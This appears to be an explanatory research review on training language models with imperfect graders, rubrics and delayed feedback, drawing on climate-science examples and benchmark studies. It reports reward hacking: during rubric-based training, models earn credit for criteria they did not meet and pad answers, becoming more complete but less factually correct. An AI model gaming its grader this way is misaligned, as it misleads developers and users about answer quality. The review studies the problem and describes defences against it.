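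Errors can also be harmful when they match answers a model already tends to give. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys consisted entirely of its own wrong answers. It finished 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on correct keys. It also received far more reward, because it could easily repeat its old mistakes, and it explored fewer alternatives. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from wrong keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in that work were right.

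Mistakes in human-written answer keys can have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Random errors therefore mainly increase the computing power needed for training, while consistent errors change what a model learns. This difference matters in fields with disputed methods. Suppose a group of climate scientists graded a model's projections and all made the same mistaken assumption about clouds. Adding graders who shared that assumption would make the scores less noisy, but would also train the model more reliably to make the same mistake.

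### A test with inexpensive graders

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reported in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) that training is "robust to erroneous rewards", which might seem to contradict this. They studied questions in medicine, law and finance that have no answer key. A grader model compared each answer with a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers tested 52 language models as graders and chose 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion adjustable numbers. Three leading models from different companies scored the results as reference graders. The study used more than 11,000 hours of processor time.

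Graders that agreed more often with the reference graders did not always produce better models. The table gives results for the largest Qwen3 model on difficult medical questions, where a perfect score is 1. Before training, the model scored 0.16.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the reference graders | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
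| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |

Developers can therefore spend much less on grading. Across the three fields, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Grading with it cost 98.8 per cent less than grading with the reference models would have. However, the researchers selected Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so a developer starting on a new task could not be sure of choosing an equally good grader.

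The results fit the distinction between random and consistent errors at least as well as they fit the paper's title. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference graders almost equally often, yet training with Gemma 4 26B doubled the model's score and training with Qwen3 8B halved it. The rate of disagreement cannot explain this difference, though whether the errors were random or consistent might. Plesner and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of error, and they do not know why training with Qwen3 8B failed. Very weak graders could also do serious harm. When LFM2 24B graded the smallest model's medical answers, the average answer shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

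The study also could not detect a bias that all the graders shared, because the reference graders were language models too. Two people reviewed 50 of one reference model's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. In law and finance, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader. The extra length could have been useful detail or padding of the kind that grader models tend to reward. The researchers did not test specifically for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They also did not repeat runs in a controlled way, so some differences between graders may be due to chance.

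### When more training makes answers worse

A grader that works well at first can become misleading as training goes on, a problem researchers call reward over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made an early measurement of it in 2022, using reward models trained on people's preferences. As training continued, a separate, more trusted measure of quality rose and then fell.

Part of the reason is that a high score can come from either a good answer or a grading error in the answer's favour. At first, many changes that raise the score also improve the answers. Once the easy improvements are gone, exploiting the grader's errors may be easier than improving the answers further. The model's answers also become less like those used to develop the grader. Pan and colleagues describe this as forcing a reward model to extrapolate to answers far from any it was trained on.

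Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a Qwen3 model on medical questions with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, they also scored its answers to a separate set of questions with a stronger grader that cost about 20 times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then fell from its peak of 31 per cent, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. If the cheap grader had been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have moved in parallel.

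Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a medical model's apparent progress was false. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that its grader had newly marked as met and checked them with three stronger models. With a weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Better grading therefore prevented much of the problem, but the model could still get credit for things it had not done. Its answers also became more complete but less factually correct, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

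Developers can reduce over-optimization. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, the final score from the stronger grader was then about 53 per cent instead of 46, though still well below its peak. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

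A simpler defence is to stop training when a more trusted score begins to fall. In mathematics that score could come from a proof checker, and in medicine from a panel of doctors or a follow-up of patients. For a climate projection, the most trusted score would come from comparing it with the climate of future decades, so a developer would have to use other evidence to decide when to stop training.

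### Why delay matters

Delay limits how many attempts anyone can score. In the medical experiments by Plesner and colleagues, one training run involved about 96,000 answers. A single processor could grade each answer in about half a second, and all of them in about 14 hours. A proof checker or a set of software tests can work at a similar speed.

The answers within one training step do not depend on each other, so a developer can score them at the same time. The steps themselves must run in order, because each one starts from the model that the previous step produced. The medical runs had about 100 steps, which would take more than three months if every score took a day to arrive, and a century if every score took a year.

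Developers can avoid waiting by continuing to train the model and using the scores when they arrive. By then the model has changed and may no longer give the answers that were scored. GRPO can correct for small differences between the current model and the version that produced the answers by comparing the probability each assigns to an answer. But it also limits how much an answer can change the model once those probabilities differ too much, so very old scores contribute little to training.

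Making more predictions at once adds little feedback when they all depend on the same outcome. A model could produce 1,000 projections of a city's rainfall for the next decade, but the developer would have only one decade of rain to score them against. If that decade happened to be unusually wet, projections that overestimated the city's typical rainfall would all tend to score well. The developer would have something closer to one independent result than to 1,000.

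Delay also makes random errors much harder to overcome. Suppose a model needs 20 independent outcomes to learn something when the scores are accurate. If the checker is wrong 45 per cent of the time, the model needs about 2,000. In programming, automated tests could produce that many results in minutes, but a field that gets one new outcome a year would need 2,000 years.

Slow outcomes could still help to correct a faster, less reliable grader. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one in some training steps. Doing this in one step out of ten repaired most of the damage in the milder cases. In the "python" case, training still collapsed unless they used the accurate checker in every other step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the word that triggered the fault, alongside correct reasoning. How often a field needs accurate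 outcomes therefore depends on how badly its quick grader goes wrong, which may be hard to know in advance.

Developers can also avoid the wait by training on past questions. But the future may not resemble the past, and the model's pretraining data may already include the outcomes.

### Learning from scores and learning from examples

Without a checker, developers can still train a model to imitate good answers. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, training with a checker outperforms imitation by more as the model gets more computing power to work on each problem.

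They compare training a pretrained model to imitate *n* correct expert solutions with training the same model on accurate scores for *n* of its own attempts, without expert solutions. The model may use up to *H* tokens on a problem. Ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, imitation can fall short of the best achievable performance by at least *H*/√*n*, while a simple method that uses scores falls short by at most *H*/*n*. If *H* and *n* are both 100, these bounds are 10 and 1. If both are 10,000, they are 100 and 1. When *n* grows in proportion to *H*, the gap between the methods grows as √*H*.

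Experts solve the same problem in different ways. One may go straight to the answer while another tries several dead ends first. Intuitively, a model that imitates both has to learn many ways of working without any signal of which are efficient, whereas scores on its own attempts show which ones worked best.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
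- The model has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt that is clearly better than its own average.
- The reward is 0 until the model reaches a correct solution and 1 for every token after that, so faster solutions earn more.
- The number of scored attempts grows at least in proportion to the token budget.

When the first assumption fails and the model's solutions vary little, imitation can do better. Setlur and colleagues found this in both an artificial puzzle and a set of mathematics problems. Their experiments also only partly support the claim about reinforcement learning. They used it on the puzzle, where the scored method improved faster as the token budget grew. Running it on the mathematics problems required too much computation, so they trained a checker and used it to choose the best of many answers. This used tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation did.

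The last assumption is especially hard to meet in a field with slow feedback. It is easy to give a model more computing power to work on a climate projection, but the theorem also requires more attempts with accurate scores. If experts cannot agree which attempts are correct, the theorem does not apply. It also does not cover gains the field might get from better pretraining or from practice on checkable tasks.

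## How far the gains carry over to other work

Reinforcement learning could still benefit fields where answers cannot be checked automatically, if practice on mathematics and code makes a model better at other things. People who doubt this often confuse the claim that AI does worse at work nobody can check quickly with the claim that it improves more slowly at that work.

Suppose that a model can complete 16-hour tasks when a program can check the result but only one-hour tasks when no program can, and that both task lengths double every four months. Uncheckable work then stays four doublings, or 16 months, behind, and a climate scientist could get a rough idea of what AI will soon do in her field from what it did in mathematics 16 months ago. But if the task length for uncheckable work doubles only every eight months, the lag grows to 22 months after a year and keeps growing, so mathematics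 would become a worse guide every year.

### Tasks with no answer key

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely shared measure of progress on checkable tasks. People first do each task, so METR knows how long it takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer.

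Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR also gave models work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored new tests of AI systems that models had designed and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR also rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when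 a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can be competent without being one that METR would use.

The models were worse at this work, but they were improving. It is much harder to say whether they were improving more slowly than at work that can be checked automatically. A tenfold increase in time horizon and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" both happened within about a year, but there is no way to convert one into the other. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

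Judgements about which research idea is better also cannot be checked automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. A Claude model wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. After removing judgements in which the researchers were not strongly confident, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing. With so few pairs, chance could shift a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

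*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a major machine-learning conference but not yet published. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to poor judgement. The agents misjudged what a publishable result would be, were poor at backing out of bad approaches, lost track of their instructions and resources, and had few ideas when the research design proved flawed. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders were comparing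 the agents' work with their own.

The lack of a checker may not be the reason for all such failures. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. A program can often check whether a form has been filled in correctly, so the lack of a checker explains little of that gap. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although the result is easy to check.

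An automatic checker can also make a model look better than it is. METR has found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass their projects' tests. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they may reject it if it is hard to read or fits badly with the rest of the program. Part of the apparent gap between programming and other work may therefore come from more lenient marking in programming.

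### Research decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most direct attempt to measure whether a model's research judgement is improving. The company picked out 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the first model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026, about 17 more of the 129.

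Mythos Preview's win rate of 64 per cent comes from moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The result therefore does not show that the model is a better researcher than the people it beat. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. At those two rates, a model would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions left room for improvement.

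Both models faced the same moments, so the selection of those moments does not explain the rise from 51 to 64 per cent. The result is therefore better evidence that the newer model improved than of how good either model is. However, the grader was also a Claude model, and newer Claude models might propose steps that such a grader tends to favour. Hindsight could also mislead the grader, since a sensible decision sometimes turns out badly.

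Anthropic also reports how often its coding agent succeeds in everyday use. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model again did the scoring, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly finished the user's tasks without needing correction. Users who cannot tell that an answer is wrong will not correct it, so this measure is least reliable for the work that is hardest to check.

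Open-ended work can also be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. It had to work out how to investigate, but it could test each guess by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. A climate scientist who suspects that a model simulates clouds incorrectly can't confirm it that quickly.

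The most striking of Anthropic's results concerns a research problem in AI safety. A weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, and the aim is to get the stronger one to perform as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The measure is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does with correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

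People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, though, so the agents could try an idea and see how well it scored. The project is therefore an example of what AI can do with a good score to aim at. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents had optimised a score on small models, which was only a stand-in for how well a method works on large ones. Climate scientists also risk finding that a method does not transfer when they develop it on a simplified simulation or on past climate.

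### Whether every ability follows the same curve

Anthropic writes that everything it can measure has "so far followed the same curve", even abilities that are hard to define, such as writing good code or solving open-ended problems. It suggests that AI may lack research taste for a time and then develop it, as happened with explaining jokes.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects something different, which is that AI will level off at a lower plateau on tasks that nobody can check. Past growth cannot easily settle this. Many abilities that grow and then level off follow an S-shaped curve:

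*L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the plateau, *k* is the rate of growth, *t* is time and *t*₀ is when the ability reaches half its plateau. Long before *t*₀, the curve is nearly *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which grows by the same percentage each month whatever *L* is. An ability that will stop at 40 and one that will stop at 100 can therefore double at the same pace for years. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but considers it unlikely that progress will stall. Its main reason is that the curves have not begun to flatten, but the same would be true in Ord's scenario if AI is still far from the plateau.

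Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, makes the case for Anthropic's side with a collection of benchmarks from outside mathematics and programming. He complains that sceptics mistake being worse at something for not improving quickly. His main examples are these:

| Work | Change that Todd reports | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judging conceptual arguments (LMCA) | Steady, rapid gains over three years | Agreement with experts' scores |
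| Designing machine-learning experiments | Faster gains since around the start of 2026 | Results achieved for the computing power used |
| Legal work (Harvey LAB) | From no tasks in March 2026 to about 16 per cent in November | Realistic tasks completed |
| Creative writing (Text Arena) | Steady gains by the best models | Readers' side-by-side preferences |

The LMCA benchmark bears most directly on judgement. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, collected more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. Todd calculates that, if the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. The estimate is consistent with METR's finding that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

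Scores on the legal benchmark also rose quickly, from nothing to 16 per cent in eight months, but a system that fails five tasks out of six is still a long way from replacing a lawyer. The two scores may not be exactly comparable, since Todd appears to take the March and November figures from different versions of the benchmark.

Some of his other evidence is about adoption more than ability. He reports that about 20 per cent of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated and that these books earned about 10 per cent of revenue. A publisher can learn something about demand from these figures, but popularity is a poor guide to whether a climate projection is sound.

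The whole collection has a deeper problem, because measuring performance on a task requires a way to score it, and that makes the task at least partly checkable. The benchmark for designing experiments is the clearest case, since a computer can measure both how good the trained model is and how much computation the training took. LMCA turns philosophy into predicting experts' scores, which a developer could train a model to do. Baig and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where researchers agree, because otherwise the right answer is unclear. A similar benchmark for climate science would have to leave out many of the questions on which climate scientists disagree, which are the ones where people most need judgement.

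Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but he thinks they are probably still improving fast and expects AI to close the gaps within a few years. He therefore disagrees with the sceptics mostly about how much slower this progress is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also faces a shortage of evidence. It says that its study of whether progress has sped up would benefit from more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, but that few benchmarks cover enough generations of models.

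### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of ordinary work, such as vague requests and missing information. Companies that use their own models can observe how well the models handle these difficulties. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

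OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where the agents' performance remained uneven. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model.

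Checkability does not fully explain that pattern. Programmers can usually test inference code by running it and measuring its speed and output, so if checkability were all that mattered, agents would do well there. Something else must have made those tasks hard, perhaps large, unfamiliar systems or goals that the person assigning the task had only half explained.

The 46 per cent figure implies a time horizon of a little under two to four hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new checkable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a still larger difference at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He estimates each model's time horizon on METR's tasks from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal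 work and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes.

In METR's formula, agents can succeed at nearly half of three-hour tasks but reliably manage only 12-minute ones if *β* is about 0.5, which means that success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Agents would then fail one short task in five, and length would not be the main cause of their failures. Unclear goals and missing context could explain this pattern, because they can spoil short jobs as easily as long ones.

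Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success rose much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data predict. This is some of the best evidence that AI improves more slowly at messier work, because it tracks performance over time in the same units as METR's measure.

The comparison still has weaknesses. It covers only four months and uses estimated horizons for METR's tasks instead of measured ones. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If researchers respond to a better agent by giving it harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agent's ability. Some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses,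 whereas METR bases its measure on tasks that people have completed. The internal tasks also differ from METR's in many ways besides checkability, so even a real difference in how fast the horizons grow would not show that a lack of automatic checks caused it.

### Pretraining as a rival explanation

Improvement on uncheckable work can come from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes the source of a model's intelligence as the training of a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. With base-2 logarithms, the pretraining penalty on a token is also the number of bits an efficient code needs to store it, so the better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file it can compress the text into. Some grasp of a scientific argument helps a model predict the next line, and no one has to grade the result.

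*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the prediction penalty of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. If the company uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that a model typically gives the correct next token about 16 per cent more probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that the first stage of training still has room to improve.

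OpenAI took these measurements on base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, so reinforcement learning on those models cannot have caused the fall. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results of models released since 2022 and dated the start of the faster decline to February 2026. Progress on Todd's benchmark for designing experiments sped up at around the same time. Someone who saw only that benchmark might credit training on automatically checked tasks for a gain that came from better pretraining.

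Pretraining also has limits as a source of judgement, because it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If most papers on a subject share a mistaken assumption, a model that reproduces the assumption will predict them better than one that avoids it. Pretraining can teach a model much of what climate scientists have argued about clouds, and their reasons, but the training penalty does not depend on which scientists turn out to be right.

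Checkers could also indirectly help fields that have none. The prediction penalty is an excellent score for new training methods because a computer can calculate it quickly and accurately. Agents that have learned to program through reinforcement learning can therefore try out ways to improve pretraining and see at once which of them work. OpenAI considers it conceivable that AI will produce a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Todd writes that finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than using more of it. If so, better pretraining methods could spread the benefits of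 checkable work quite widely, even if a model learned nothing about the climate from practising mathematics.

### What reinforcement learning can take credit for

Suppose that over a year AI gains 30 points on a test of checkable work and 20 points on a comparable test of uncheckable work. The 20 points could come entirely from transfer from practice on mathematics and code, entirely from better pretraining, or, most likely, from a mixture of the two. The totals alone are not enough to work out the proportions. The extra 10 points on checkable work are more likely to come from reinforcement learning, but developers also focus more on programming and have more data for it.

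Comparing one commercial model with the next does not solve this problem, because a company usually changes several things at once. A new model may have better pretraining, more training on automatically checked tasks, more time to think and better tools. Its developer may also have trained it directly on work that cannot be checked automatically, using example answers from experts or scores from a grader model. Any of these changes could raise its score on LMCA or on Anthropic's test of next steps.

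A controlled study of transfer would train several copies of one pretrained model. It would train one copy on mathematics and code with a checker, and another for the same amount on ordinary text. It would train a third with random scores, because some models improve even when the scores contain no information, as Qwen did. Experts would then judge the copies' answers on tasks such as assessing a scientific argument, without knowing which copy wrote which answer. If the copy trained with a checker did best, transfer would be the likely reason.

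How far the gains carry over probably depends on what the uncheckable work requires. Mathematics and programming reward habits such as breaking a problem into parts, looking for counterexamples and going back when an approach fails, which are useful in almost any science. But these habits do not include knowing how far to trust a patchy rainfall record, or what to conclude when two respectable simulations disagree. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering but could not tell what would count as a worthwhile result.

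## Training with graders in place of checkers

Developers can also train a model directly on work that has no checker, without waiting for gains in mathematics and code to carry over. A grader model scores the answers, and the reinforcement learning is otherwise the same. The difficulty is getting scores that are good enough to train on.

The simplest method is to ask the grader for one overall mark out of ten. Many recent methods give it a rubric instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea back to educational testing. In the most detailed kind of rubric, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the grader decides only whether the answer meets each one.

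### A rubric for advice on flood risk

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind for reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and in one version of the method these labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake. The answer's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

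*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. A checkable task is the special case where there is only one criterion and a program decides whether the answer meets it.

Suppose a town has to replace a storm drain and asks how flood risk will change by 2060. The table shows a made-up rubric with these weights, and the points three answers would earn.

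| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that downpours are likely to get heavier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gives a range for the change in rainfall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| States which emissions the range assumes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mentions local causes of flooding, such as paving | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Compares the cost of a larger pipe with flood damage | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
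| Avoids presenting a projection as certain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | **4.6** | **0.78** | **0.43** | **1.00** |

Answer A is short and gives a range for the heaviest hour of rain. Answer B confidently predicts a single figure and adds sensible remarks about paving and cost. The rubric ranks these two correctly. Answer C touches on every topic in the rubric, but its range is for the total rain in a year. Drains overflow in short downpours, so an engineer could not size a pipe from an annual total. C still gets full marks. If these three answers formed a training group, the update would reinforce C six times as strongly as A.

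The town's engineers could change the second criterion to ask for the heaviest hourly rainfall. But they would have to think of the mistake first, and the grader would have to identify which kind of rainfall each answer meant. Even then, an answer with an invented range for hourly rainfall would earn the points.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem when they trained their medical model with the stronger grader. They asked three leading models to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original. With the rubric, the three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they chose the original's on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

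The rubrics strongly favoured completeness. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not test whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

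Graders also misapply rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that three stronger models all rejected into three types. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weaker of two graders made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

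### What rubrics add to a single mark

Rubrics can still be much better than the alternatives. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 other conversations from the set.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
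| One overall mark | 23.9% |
| One mark, given after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights for each criterion. Much of the benefit came from the reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer did hardly better than comparing responses directly with the reference.

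The same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in training and in the main tests, so some of the improvement could have come from learning what that grader scores highly. A separate test used multiple-choice science questions, which can be marked against an answer key. On that test, training with rubrics gave scores up to 7 per cent higher than training with overall marks, compared with up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench. Part of the advantage therefore did not depend on the grader.

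Developers can also use a program instead of a grader to check some criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about images. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies the relevant value from the trained model's answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A grader handles the other criteria, and an answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward. Across 15 benchmarks, the trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the original. Most of this gain did not require a rubric, since ordinary training with answer checks scored only 0.8 to 1.7 points lower than this method.

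### Turning expert opinion into a score

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard built a rubric using a small amount of expert time. They wanted to train a model to rewrite people's questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the question, and checked a grader's scores against expert judgements they had set aside. The final reward combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search had worked.

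Training needs differing scores within a group. Only 6.5 per cent of groups had them with a binary reward for finding the answer, compared with about 44 per cent with the combined reward. The experts' rubric explains little of this difference, because a graded measure of search success without the rubric reached 41.4 per cent.

The rubric affected what the model learned. The table shows how often a passage containing the answer appeared among the top three search results.

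| Method | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained with the binary reward | 68.0% |
| Trained with the graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Trained with the search measure and the rubric | 74.0% |

The best model scored 6 points higher than the one trained with the binary reward, but only about 2 points higher than leaving the question unchanged. The graded search measure also provided many groups with differing scores but produced no improvement, so having such groups was not enough. The tests used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so the results do not show how well the method would work on financial questions that only an expert can judge.

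### Comparing answers with a reference

A grader that knows little about a subject may judge better when it is given a good answer for reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 open models pairs of answers and measured how often each model preferred the same answer as people did. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with people 72.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a reference answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and told the graders to use it to check facts and penalise unnecessary material. Agreement rose to 79.1 per cent. Supplying a reference with little guidance on how to use it helped much less. References also raised agreement among the graders themselves from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent.

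Shi and colleagues used this kind of grading for training. A model first learned to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. It then wrote several answers, judged them against the reference and trained on the resulting preferences. On two benchmarks of general helpfulness, models trained this way averaged 5.3 and 3.6 points higher than models that judged their own answers without references.

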